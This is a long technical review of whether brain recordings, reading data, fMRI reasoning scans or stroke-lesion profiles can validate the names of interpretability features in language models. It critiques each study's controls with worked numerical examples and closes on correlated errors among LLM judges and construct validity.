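As a further check, Andric tested whether the text properties behind the atlas predict the blood response in fMRI recordings of the same listeners. The test compared the average correlation with the average from randomly permuted data. If the response is assumed to peak after four seconds, the correlation for embedding change was 0.089, compared with 0.072 in the permuted data (p = 0.001), and for log frequency it was 0.082, compared with 0.073 (p = 0.009). Part of speech had no significant effect.

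Under the more usual assumption of a peak after six seconds, embedding change and frequency were no longer significant (p = 0.071 and 0.082), and part of speech became significant (p = 0.039). The effects were also inconsistent across listeners. Andric describes the check as exploratory and interprets it only for the group as a whole.

The check tested the inputs to the atlas, so even a strong result would not have validated the axes. It could show that the brain responds to word frequency, but not that axis 15 captures this response or that the matching direction in TinyLlama resembles anything in the brain.

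### What the atlas keeps from the recordings

The regression's prediction for a window at time t has the form

p̂(t) = B f(t) + c

where f(t) is the list of text properties, B is a table of weights and c is a constant. Averaging the predictions over all the windows assigned to a word gives its entry in the atlas:

a(word) = B f̄(word) + c

Here f̄(word) is the average of the text properties over those windows. The recordings determine B and c, which are the same for every word, so words differ in the atlas only because their average text properties differ.

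Suppose that the brain state is a single number, that word frequency is the only text property, and that the regression gives p̂ = 2 + 0.5f, where p̂ is the predicted brain state and f is log frequency. If "doctor" and "funeral" both have a log frequency of 4, both get an atlas entry of 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Even if the recorded brain responses averaged 3.1 for "doctor" and 5.2 for "funeral", the atlas would not show the difference. The recordings determine the weights that turn text properties into predicted brain states, but the atlas contains no separate measurement for any word.

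This is an inference from Andric's published description, and the public code offers a way to check it. If the inference is right, two words with the same text properties in all their windows must have the same entry. (Entries can differ slightly when the predictions come from several regressions, each fitted to different stories.)

ICA may remove much of the remaining influence of the recordings. Its usual first step, called whitening, rescales the data so that every axis has the same variance and no two axes are correlated. With one text property, this amounts to subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Take three words with log frequencies of 2, 4 and 6:

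| | Entries in the atlas | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on real recordings, p̂ = 2 + 0.5f | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| Regression on unrelated noise, p̂ = 7 − 0.01f | 6.98, 6.96, 6.94 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

In the second regression, the relationship is very weak and has the opposite sign. After rescaling, the two atlases are identical except for the sign, which ICA does not determine. The same holds with several text properties, as long as ICA keeps every independent dimension of variation in the atlas. ICA would then find the same axes from almost any recordings, because whitening reverses any stretching and mixing by B.

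How closely this applies to the real atlas depends on how the regression represents the text. If each of the three properties is a single number, as the name "POS id" suggests for part of speech, the regression has nine inputs, one for each property at each of the three lags. The atlas from a single regression could then vary in at most nine independent ways, so at least 11 of the 20 axes would have to come from something else, such as small differences between regressions or rounding error.

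If the regression instead has a separate yes-or-no input for every part of speech, the atlas could vary in more than 20 ways. ICA would then normally keep the 20 combinations with the largest variance, and B would influence which ones those are. The recordings would therefore help select mixtures of text properties, but they would still add no information about individual words.

The influence of the recordings also depends on how well the regression predicts them, which Andric does not report. Wang and colleagues compared theta-band activity between listeners and found an average correlation of 0.009 across all sensors, with a maximum of 0.456. They measured the strength of the rhythm, not phase locking, so the result isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that much of the theta-band signal is unrelated to the stories. If the regression predicted held-out recordings no better than chance,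 B would be mostly noise, and we couldn't tell this from the finished axes.

### Andric's case against circularity

Andric rebuilt the atlas several times to address the objection that the axes "simply recover text statistics". Removing embedding change left the four main axes largely intact, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 between the old and new versions. Replacing the GPT vectors with static word vectors from word2vec, an older method, gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.93.

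These results are good evidence that the axes don't depend on GPT. They would also have ruled out one kind of circular error, in which a language model's own representation is mistaken for a fact about the brain. But both versions still relied on word frequency and part of speech, so the results can't show that the axes contain information from the recordings.

Removing the other text properties had much larger effects. Without part of speech, correlations for the axes linked to it fell below 0.3. Without log frequency, the correlation between the old and new frequency axes fell to 0.19, so they shared less than 4% of their variance. In the published method, only the text properties can distinguish one word from another, so a frequency axis was unlikely to reappear once log frequency was removed. It might have reappeared from the brain's response to rare and common words if the atlas had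 stored recorded responses.

Andric accepts the main consequence and calls the frequency axis "supervised rather than emergent". Andric also treats part-of-speech results as sanity checks, since part of speech was an input. This applies to the function/content and noun/verb axes, the only two of the four with significant effects in all three models. Those effects show that each model has usable directions for these distinctions, but they don't show that the directions are more closely related to the brain.

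The animacy axis is more likely to contain information beyond the inputs. Animate and inanimate words still differed along it (d = 0.53) after Andric removed the effects of frequency, surprisal and word length. However, this comparison didn't control for part of speech. Chinese tagging schemes often give personal names their own tag, so the part-of-speech input may already carry some information about animacy. Steering along the axis had only a small effect on the share of animate words in the text (d = 0.17).

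Stability across listeners is also weak evidence that the axes come from the brain. Andric split the 12 listeners into two groups and found 12 relationships between axes and word ratings that appeared in both. The correlations in the second group were small, for example 0.08 for concreteness and 0.09 for pleasantness. All the listeners heard the same stories, so the regressions for both groups used the same text properties as inputs. The axes could therefore agree even if the groups' brain responses had nothing in common.

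The same applies to a version of the atlas in which every prediction came from regressions fitted to other stories. Its axes correlated with the original axes at 0.82 to 0.97. Predicting held-out stories prevents a regression from memorising their recordings, but the predictions still depend only on the text properties of those stories.

In one test, Andric replaced the PLV with a brain measure that is less affected by a single source reaching several sensors, using 4 listeners and only some of the stories. The correlation with the original axis was 0.74 for the frequency axis and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the others. The recordings may have some influence on these other axes, but using fewer stories also changes the words and their text properties, so the cause of the lower correlations is unclear. Repeating the test with the original measure on the same listeners and stories would separate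 the two explanations.

### A right angle in 2,048 dimensions

The brain-derived frequency axis and the labelled-word contrast were almost exactly at right angles (cosine 0.0104). Andric suggests that the model has at least two kinds of frequency direction, one that directly reflects word statistics and a "more naturalistic" one that came from the atlas.

In a space with this many dimensions, a cosine near zero is what we should expect from two unrelated directions. Take any fixed direction as the first axis of the space. The cosine between it and a random vector of length 1 is then the vector's first entry. The squares of all n entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the average entry is zero. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

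1/√n = 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022

About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043, and about 36% are closer to a right angle than Andric's pair, so the figure of 0.0104 is no evidence of a special relationship between the two directions. Unrelated directions in a model may have larger cosines than this calculation predicts, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but that would not make a value near zero more informative.

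Two directions with so little overlap can both raise word frequency, just as vectors at right angles raised the same score in the toy model. A researcher could find many such directions without brain data. Also, the labelled-word contrast is a difference between averages, while the brain-derived axis is a set of probe weights, so the two could have a low cosine even if both tracked frequency in the same way.

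Comparing the brain-derived axis with the text probe would be more informative, because both are sets of regression weights. If the cosine between them were high, the brain-derived axis would look like a modified frequency probe. Andric doesn't report this cosine.

### Shuffling the recordings against the text

The most direct test of the brain's contribution would keep the text and procedure the same but break the link between the recordings and the words. Andric reports no such test. The steering experiment does compare the frequency axis with a random direction, but that direction is unrelated to both the recordings and the text properties. The comparison therefore shows that the frequency axis is better than an arbitrary vector, but not that the recordings made it better.

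A similar control overturned an influential result about decoding words from MEG. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, examined a decoder that takes a three-second window of the recording from the start of each word and processes all the windows in a sentence together. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the decoder can infer how far apart the words began, and therefore roughly how long each word lasted. These durations help it predict the words, because "the" is much shorter than most nouns.

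On the 50 most frequent words, where guessing gives 2%, the decoder was right 22.3% of the time with real recordings and 22.0% with synthetic signals that contained no brain activity. A version that received only the gaps between words reached 22.9%. Without the synthetic comparison, the 22.3% would have looked like strong evidence that the decoder was using brain activity.

Other researchers shuffle real recordings, which preserves their statistical properties better than synthetic signals do. Merlin and Toneva used shuffled recordings to train their control models. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes speech models trained to predict fMRI recordings and baseline models trained on randomly permuted ones. Training on the permuted recordings made the baseline models much worse at predicting brain responses, so the correct pairing of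 speech and recordings mattered in that experiment.

*BrainLLM* (2023), which generates text from fMRI recordings and a written prompt, also uses permuted recordings as its main baseline. A language model with an added brain input can learn to imitate the style of the training text even when that input is uninformative, so comparing it with an ordinary language model would exaggerate the brain's contribution.

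For Andric's atlas, the control could work as follows:

1. Pair each story's text with the recordings of a different story, cut to the same length. This keeps the rhythms and slow drift of real recordings, as well as every relationship between the text properties.
2. Fit the regressions again, build a new atlas, apply ICA and train a new adapter.
3. Measure how well the regressions predict held-out recordings, how closely the new axes match the original ones, and how much the new frequency direction changes word frequency in TinyLlama.
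4. Repeat this with many different pairings to see how much the results vary by chance.

If ICA keeps all the variation in the atlas, the shuffled version should contain nearly the same frequency axis, and steering with it should again give a d of about 0.9. The axis's name and effect would then come from the text properties. If the shuffled axes were clearly different, or steering with them worked less well, the correct recordings must have influenced the mixture of text properties in each axis.

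Passing this test would not give the atlas a separate measurement for each word. Getting those measurements would require averaging the recorded states themselves for each word, then checking whether a word's average in one group of listeners is more similar to its average in another group than to the averages of other words with the same frequency and part of speech. With 12 listeners and the average word occurring fewer than six times, most entries would probably be too noisy, so the first attempt might have to use only the most common words.

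MEG does carry some information of this kind. When Jayalath and Parker Jones processed each window separately, which removed the timing clue, the decoder still identified 9.5% of words. They had about 80 hours of recordings from one listener, compared with about six hours from each listener in Wang and colleagues' dataset. Averaging the decoder's outputs over several occurrences of the same word also improved its reconstruction of sentences. With five occurrences per word and a language model, the decoder got 36.6% of words wrong on a set of 100 sentences chosen for clinical use.

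## Do individual recordings, reasoning scans or stroke data make better anchors?

Andric's MEG atlas appears to contain no separate measurement for any word, which limits what the recordings can add to a direction's name. Three studies from 2026 use human data differently. One fits a separate probe to each reader's recordings, another steers models towards brain scans of people solving logic problems, and a third compares the errors of damaged models with those of stroke patients.

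### One probe for each reader

Companies are starting to put EEG sensors into headbands and earbuds. *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space* (Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish, 2026) asks whether a language model could adapt to the wearer. It uses ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes the first 12 readers, who each read for four to six hours, and a later set added 18 more. The eye tracker shows which word a person is looking at, so researchers can match the EEG to single words even though people read at their own pace.

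For each word and reader, Subramanian and colleagues had 40 measurements of EEG power, one for each combination of eight frequency bands and five ways of defining when the person was reading the word. They also had the size of the reader's pupils and the number of fixations, meaning the times the eyes stopped on the word. They ran the sentences through Qwen 2.5 7B, compressed its activations from 3,584 entries to 50 by principal component analysis, and fitted a ridge regression for each reader:

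ŷᵢ = βᵢ·x + bᵢ

Here x is the compressed activation for a word, and each reader i has their own weights βᵢ and constant bᵢ. For comparison, a shared probe used one set of weights for all 30 readers. The table gives the rank correlation between the values predicted from layer 24 and the real values, on sentences left out of training.

| Measurement | Reader's own probe | Shared probe |
|---|---|---|
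| EEG power at 40–49.5 Hz (high gamma) | 0.183 | 0.020 |
| Pupil size | 0.261 | 0.071 |
| Total reading time | 0.269 | 0.247 |
| Number of fixations | 0.234 | 0.231 |

The individual probes did better on all 40 EEG measurements. A correlation of 0.183 means that the probe accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks, but EEG for a single word is very noisy. Fixation count was a negative control. As expected, a separate probe for each reader did not help much there, because fixation count depends mostly on the word.

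The shared probe may have had an unfair disadvantage. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the effects of word frequency, word length, position in the sentence and surprisal from each reader's data, the shared probe's score rose from 0.020 to 0.057 for high gamma and from 0.071 to 0.118 for pupil size. Removing useful information should not normally improve a probe, so the adjustment probably helped by also removing each reader's average level. The two groups read different sentences, so a shared probe fitted to unadjusted data could fit a difference between the groups of people as if it were an effect of the text.

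After the adjustment, the individual probes scored 0.169 for high gamma and 0.181 for pupil size. This reduced the advantage for high gamma from ninefold to about threefold and removed two thirds of the advantage for pupil size. The advantages remained statistically significant.

Subramanian and colleagues then used pupil size, not EEG, to test whether each reader's direction was specific to that reader and stable over time. A probe had an average correlation of 0.369 with its own reader's pupil size and 0.143 with that of other readers. The 0.369 is hard to reconcile with the 0.261 in the table, which should measure the same thing. Testing probes on their own training sentences could explain the difference, but with only the first 12 readers the discrepancy went the other way, with 0.227 in this test and 0.265 in the table. Even at 0.261, the probes worked better on their own readers than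 on others.

To test stability, the researchers fitted one probe to the first half of each reader's session and another to the second half. The average cosine between the two was 0.824, compared with 0.351 between probes for different people. This is good evidence of a lasting individual pattern in pupil size, but pupil size is not brain activity, and the study doesn't report the same comparison for high gamma.

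### Could drift over the session explain the EEG result?

EEG signals change over a session for reasons unrelated to the text. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) lists fatigue, attention, muscle and eye movements, and changes in electrode contact. Subramanian and colleagues kept the words of each sentence together but assigned whole sentences to training and test sets at random, so a test sentence could still have neighbours in the training set. They didn't include time in the session among the properties they removed.

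Drift could produce much of the pattern they report. Suppose reader A's high-gamma power averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive blocks of sentences, while reader B's averages 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average over both readers is 2.5 in every block, so a shared probe has no difference between blocks to predict. A probe for reader A can predict that reader's power if the activations contain any information about which block a sentence is in, but it will fail on reader B. A researcher would find an individual direction that doesn't transfer, even though neither reader's brain had responded to the words.

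*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) is about a dispute over whether drift explained the success of classifiers for visual stimuli. The researchers could reproduce the drift effect in their own data only when they deliberately added slow drift and fitted a separate classifier to each person. The individual probes, unlike the shared one, are also fitted separately to each person.

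The controls do not rule out drift as the cause of the individual advantage for EEG. Fixation count does not rely on electrodes, which can lose contact, so it might show no individual advantage even if drift caused all of the advantage for EEG. Shuffling the EEG responses among the words reduced the correlation to 0.001, but it would also have removed any effect of drift. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results to Qwen, but we would expect this with or without drift because the recordings were the same.

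Replacing the activations with static word vectors reduced the score for high gamma from 0.183 to 0.057. Subramanian and colleagues take this as evidence that the individual signal depends on a language model's representation of context. But context also helps identify the sentence and its subject, and a probe would need that information to exploit drift.

There are also reasons to think that drift is not the whole explanation. ZuCo shows separate sentences, not a continuous story, so an activation can predict when a sentence was read only if similar sentences appeared close together. The data also seem to contain less drift than full EEG recordings. *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to tell which of 14 blocks a sentence came from. The classifiers were highly accurate with separate values for each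 electrode, mostly confusing neighbouring blocks, but only slightly better than chance with averages over all electrodes, which Subramanian and colleagues also used. However, a correlation of 0.183 is small, so even weak drift could account for a noticeable part of it.

The existing recordings would allow a better test. *Fast and Slow Rhythms of Naturalistic Reading* notes that the first 12 readers read their 300 sentences in six blocks, so researchers could fit each probe to the early blocks and test it on the late ones. Readings of the same sentence on different days would be more informative. ZuCo was not designed to provide them, but Hollenstein and colleagues mention 48 sentences that the first group read on two different days, once for comprehension and once while looking for a particular fact. The change of task complicates the comparison, but electrode drift from one day shouldn't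 carry over to the next.

### Fifty random directions work as well

Subramanian and colleagues also replaced the 50 principal components with 50 random directions at right angles to one another. The individual probes then scored 0.179 for high gamma, almost the same as before. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread broadly across activation space.

This result also makes it difficult to speak of "the direction" for a reader. Each probe's weights must lie in the 50-dimensional subspace that the researchers chose. If we project a vector of length 1 onto a random 50-dimensional subspace of a space with 3,584 dimensions, its remaining length is about

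√(50/3584) ≈ 0.12

The cosine between a probe found through principal components and one found through random directions can therefore be at most about 0.12. The two probes predict high gamma about equally well but point in almost unrelated directions. This matters to a researcher who wants to steer the model, because adding one vector could have a very different effect from adding the other.

Subramanian and colleagues didn't steer the model, but they suggest that a future system could add a person's direction while writing text for that person. An accurate name for such a direction would be something like "predicts this reader's high-gamma power", rather than anything the reader thinks or prefers. The researchers connect gamma with the processing of meaning, but scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity at the same frequencies.

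### Steering a model towards a brain scan

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, changed what models compute, using fMRI recordings of ten adults who judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Some problems were about categories (all blons are pink, and Ken is a blon), and others were about order (Ned is slower than Max). The invented words made it harder to answer from general knowledge. Participants answered 86% of the 70 problems correctly, and the ten language models answered between 71% and 97% correctly.

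Xiao and colleagues first measured how well the models' activations predicted activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to deduction. The average score was about 76% of the noise ceiling over all problems, but only about 27% when they analysed category problems and order problems separately. Before dividing by the ceiling, the correlations were roughly 0.20 and 0.08. Much of the higher score therefore comes from telling the two kinds of problem apart. Even untrained models scored above zero on the mixed set, probably because the two kinds of problem are worded differently.

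To find a steering direction, the researchers fitted a ridge regression from a model's activation x to a person's brain response y:

ŷ = Wx + b

They then took a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right, and calculated how to change x to make Wx more similar to the person's response. If the measure of similarity is half the squared error with its sign reversed, the direction is

g = Wᵀ(y − Wx)

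The term in brackets is the gap between the two brain patterns, and Wᵀ converts that gap into a change in activation space. For example, take the activation x = (3, 1) and a two-voxel brain response y = (2, 4). Suppose W leaves the first entry alone and doubles the second, so that Wx = (3, 2). The gap is then (−1, 2), which Wᵀ converts into the direction (−1, 4). Adding a tenth of that direction to x gives (2.9, 1.4) and reduces the squared gap from 5 to 2.25.

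In most experiments, Xiao and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, which gives similar directions. They also deliberately left the constant b out of the comparison. With squared error, this omission adds the same vector, Wᵀb, to the direction for every problem. Steering worked better with this shift than without it, so the most effective directions don't simply lead to the activation that best predicts the person's scan.

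The researchers applied the change to the outputs of attention blocks in the middle half of the layers. They took up to 200 small steps and kept the total change within a fixed limit. Every five steps they checked whether the model now answered correctly, and if it did, they stopped and counted a success. They counted a problem as corrected if the scan of any one of the ten people worked. With a large enough limit, they corrected every error in all six models they tested this way, many more than when they used random numbers in place of the scans.

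The procedure depends on knowing the correct answers, because it selects the model's mistakes, uses only people who were right, and stops when the model is right. Each question has only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrects it. When Xiao and colleagues steered on problems the models had already answered correctly, up to 38% of the answers became wrong. They had expected some harm, because a person's brain response to an easy problem may be nearer to the boundary between "True" and "False" than the model's activation.

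In a stricter test, the researchers averaged the successful directions for each kind of problem and added the average to each model's activations on new problems. This improved four of the six models. Randomly chosen directions did not help, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had built the averaged direction only from vectors that had already corrected errors. A fairer comparison would average the random vectors that had also corrected errors.

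The averaged direction might also just change how readily a model answers "True". The new problems had equal numbers of true and false conclusions, so a model that answers "True" too often would score higher if pushed towards "False", even if its reasoning did not improve. The detailed results combine true and false conclusions within each type of problem, so they cannot rule this out.

### What the 13-point gain compares

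Xiao and colleagues also trained models with the brain data, which is where their largest reported gain comes from. The training objective was

L = CE − λS

where CE is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer, S is the similarity to the brain responses on problems the model originally got wrong, and λ sets its weight. They compared each model with a version trained on the correct answers alone.

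Across the ten models, adding the brain data raised accuracy on new category and order problems by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points, with an average of 2.2. This average is a better guide to how much the scans help than the 13-point gain, which was for one model, Mistral-7B, on a different type of problem, such as "if P then Q". That gain compares the best of five runs with brain data (83.7%) to the best of five without (70.5%).

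Even that gain doesn't depend entirely on brain data. The table shows the results when the researchers replaced the scans from deduction regions with something else.

| Replacement | Correcting errors by steering | Training alongside correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Fewer errors corrected | Some gain, but less than with scans |
| Random directions | Fewer errors corrected | Not applicable |
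| The correct answers, coded as numbers | Not reported | No better than random numbers |
| Scans from other brain regions | Fewer errors corrected | Not reported |
| The same person's scans of other problems | Not reported | Not reported |

The difference between scans and random numbers is evidence that something in the recordings helps, but it doesn't show what, because real scans differ from random numbers in many ways. They have patterns common to all problems, they differ between types of problem, and they may reveal which answer the person gave. People answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the "deduction" regions included the precentral gyrus, part of which controls hand movements. The researchers used only problems that a person had answered correctly, so any trace of the button press in the scans would also indicate the correct answer.

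The control that used coded answers makes it less likely that this explains the training results, but the researchers ran no such control for steering. They could pair each problem with the same person's scan from another problem of the same type and with the same answer, which would preserve the button press and the general properties of fMRI. If steering still worked as well, the useful information would not be about how the person solved that particular problem.

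Xiao and colleagues repeated the work with recordings of 20 people who compared pictures by shape and texture, and gave the models written descriptions of the pictures. Steering corrected about 80% of errors, again more than with random numbers, so the method doesn't depend on one set of scans. On the original problems, though, training with brain data did not consistently improve the standard score for predicting brain activity, so the models could answer better without their activations becoming more brain-like by that measure.

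### Giving a language model a "stroke"

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task needs them. Damage can show that. When injury to a region regularly causes the same language problem, neurologists infer that the region is necessary for some part of language. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, propose using this evidence as an external standard for language models. (Two of them have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.) They used data from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and proceeded in three steps:

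1. They classified patients' mistakes when naming pictures or completing sentences. Calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one. They then trained regressions to predict the damage in each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of each kind of error. They had 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.
2. They damaged Vicuna-13B, a language model that can name pictures when combined with a vision system. They multiplied some of the weights in one of its 40 layers by random factors, varying the layer, the share of weights and the size of the change. They gave each damaged version the same tests.
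3. They fed the model's error proportions into the regressions to predict a brain lesion, and compared it with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's.

The score for each damaged version is the correlation between these two lesions across the 24 regions. The baseline uses five random patients instead of the five most similar ones. The matched patients gave a higher correlation than the random ones in 67.1% of 1,987 versions on picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 on sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

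For naming, a random group of patients might do about as well as the matched ones. Suppose three random groups have correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 with the predicted lesion. Their average is 0.63, so two of the three (67%) beat it, although the average gain is zero. This imbalance is common because correlations can't go above 1 but can fall a long way. It would produce results close to the reported 67% success rate and average gain of 0.013. Fridriksson and colleagues also calculated how often random groups beat the matched one for each damaged version, which avoids the problem, but they do not report how many versions passed that test.

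The result for sentences is harder to dismiss in this way, because the average gain of 0.071 is close to the median of 0.081. The very small p-values are still misleading for both tasks, because they are calculated as if every damaged version were an independent trial, although many differ only slightly in the amount of noise.

### Why a made-up error profile could pass

A more basic problem with the comparison is that both lesions come from the same patients. The regression estimates the typical lesion for a given mixture of errors, and averaging the lesions of the five most similar patients estimates the same thing. The two should therefore tend to agree for any mixture of errors that patients commonly make, whatever produced that mixture.

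Suppose that patients who make only semantic errors have damage of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three regions, and patients who make only phonemic errors have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Now invent a profile with 80% semantic and 20% phonemic errors. The regression predicts damage of

0.8 × (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.52, 0.40, 0.28)

The five closest patients all make semantic errors, so their average is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), which correlates with the prediction at 1. A random group of two patients who make semantic errors and three who make phonemic errors averages (0.36, 0.40, 0.44), which correlates with it at −1. The invented profile therefore passes easily, although no language model was involved.

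Real lesions vary much more, and the regressions explained at most 26% of the variance in any region, so real profiles would pass less often. The necessary control is to generate many random profiles within the human range and put them through the same test. If about two thirds beat the baseline, the result would not be specific to language models. Fridriksson and colleagues report no such control in the paper or its supplement. The supplement does show that the model's error profiles fell within the range of the patients' profiles, where we would expect invented profiles to pass too. Testing profiles from real patients whose data the regressions had not used would also help show how high a score the method allows.

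The same problem affects a second result. When versions of the model made mostly semantic errors, the predicted lesions were in the ventral stream, lower in the brain, while versions with more phonemic errors had predicted lesions in the dorsal stream, higher up. Human patients show the same division. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may come from the patient data, and no other source seems likely. The regressions predict lesions from error proportions using a fixed formula, which already associates semantic errors with ventral damage.

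For the same reason, a predicted lesion can't contain more information about the model than the error proportions do. The proportions themselves show that semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20, and that damage to the first five layers had less effect. Phonemic errors were much rarer than in patients, perhaps because the model produces whole words or large pieces of words instead of assembling sounds.

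These results don't name a direction, because the researchers added noise to a randomly chosen part of a layer, and two damaged versions of the model that make the same kind of errors may have lost quite different information. The error categories could still help test whether a direction's name is right. If a direction represents word meaning, removing it should produce more errors like "goat" for "sheep", while removing a direction for spelling or sound should produce more errors like "sheeb". This test would need the clinical classification of errors, but not data on brain lesions.

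### What the three add to a name

The reading and reasoning studies have an advantage over Andric's atlas because they use the recorded response to a particular word or problem. The stroke study uses real lesions, but only error proportions link it to the model.

These studies also support different claims. The individual probes are evidence that activations contain information related to a reader's recordings, although the share due to drift is unknown. Xiao and colleagues go further and show that directions calculated with brain data can change a model's answers, and that scans work better than random numbers. They don't show what the directions represent. "Deduction", "inclination to answer True" and "the person's button press" are all possible names, and they predict different results on problems where the correct answer is "False" or where people answer without pressing a button.

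New recordings made to test a name would give better evidence for it. For instance, a researcher could steer a model along the direction that predicts high gamma in reader A, then have both A and B read the resulting text without knowing which passages came from the steered model. If the name is right, high-gamma power should rise in A and rise less, or not at all, in B. Drift in the original session could not produce that result if the researcher mixed steered and ordinary passages in random order.

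## Does an anchor outside the model reduce self-referential error?

An anchor outside the model reduces self-referential error only if it can also distinguish right names from wrong ones. Suppose a language model proposes names for 1,000 features and 200 of the names are wrong. The table shows the results when different checkers review all 1,000.

| Checker | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Wrong share of accepted names |
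|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and informative | 720 (90%) | 40 (20%) | 5% |
| Shares the proposer's mistakes | 720 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 18% |
| Independent but noisy | 440 (55%) | 90 (45%) | 17% |

In general, if e is the share of proposed names that are wrong, a is the chance that the checker accepts a right name and b is the chance that it accepts a wrong one,

wrong share = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

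For a given e, the result depends only on the ratio b/a, which is 0.22 for the informative checker, 0.82 for the noisy one and 0.89 for the dependent one, which shares the proposer's mistakes. The noisy checker is therefore hardly better than the dependent one, and it also rejects 360 correct names. A brain recording only weakly related to the text could easily be this noisy.

One advantage of independent noise is that more data can reduce it. If three noisy checkers make independent errors and a name has to pass all of them, the share of wrong names falls to 12%, although only about 150 names pass. If all three instead made the proposer's mistakes on the same names, the share would still be 18%.

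### How often do language models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself, so these shared errors lead it to overestimate the accuracy of weaker models.

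Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how many independent judges a group of model judges is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main group combined five open models with two prompts each, for ten judges in all. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4.

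To see what this means for checking, take two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.08² = 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

of cases. When one judge is wrong, the other is therefore wrong about 60% of the time. If we keep only the cases where they agree, the error rate falls from 8% to 5%. Independent judges would have reduced it to less than 1%.

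When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, measured by how well the open models did, the correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed on the same dataset, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain it. The leading models shared few errors with the open ones (a correlation of 0.07), so adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of this mixed group was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

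A different kind of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a different type of system for scoring text. Possible causes include similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters. In the last case, some of the shared "errors" could be faults in the labels.

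None of these experiments tested names for features, so the figures may differ there. They do suggest treating agreement between models cautiously, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) does. The paper used several models to classify claims from 50 interpretability papers and had people judge about 25 of the claims separately. It called the models' agreement a consistency check because the models had learned from similar text.

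### Checking a name when no criterion is good enough

Psychologists have long had to name attributes they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of a construct that no single criterion adequately defines.

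In Cronbach and Meehl's example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety looks like the better name if the scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. No single result decides the matter, because each tests a different prediction from a theory about what anxiety is connected to. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of connections a nomological network.

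A direction's name needs a similar network, including predictions about what the direction should not track. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this requirement into a test that measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods.

Suppose a language model and a group of readers each rate 200 passages for fear and anger. The correlations between their ratings are:

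| | Fear (model) | Anger (model) | Fear (readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (model) | 0.75 | | |
| Fear (readers) | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| Anger (readers) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The model's ratings correlate with the readers' at 0.40 for fear and 0.42 for anger. This meets Campbell and Fiske's first condition, that two methods should agree about the same property. These correlations should also be higher than those between one method's fear ratings and the other's anger ratings, which are 0.33 and 0.35. They are, but only slightly.

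The ratings fail the next condition, that the same property measured by different methods should correlate more strongly than different properties measured by the same method. The model's fear and anger ratings have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. Much of what both methods detect may therefore be general unpleasantness. A researcher who calculated only the 0.40 would have missed this and might have named a direction "fear" on the strength of it. (A fourth condition compares the pattern of correlations between properties across methods, and needs at least three properties.)

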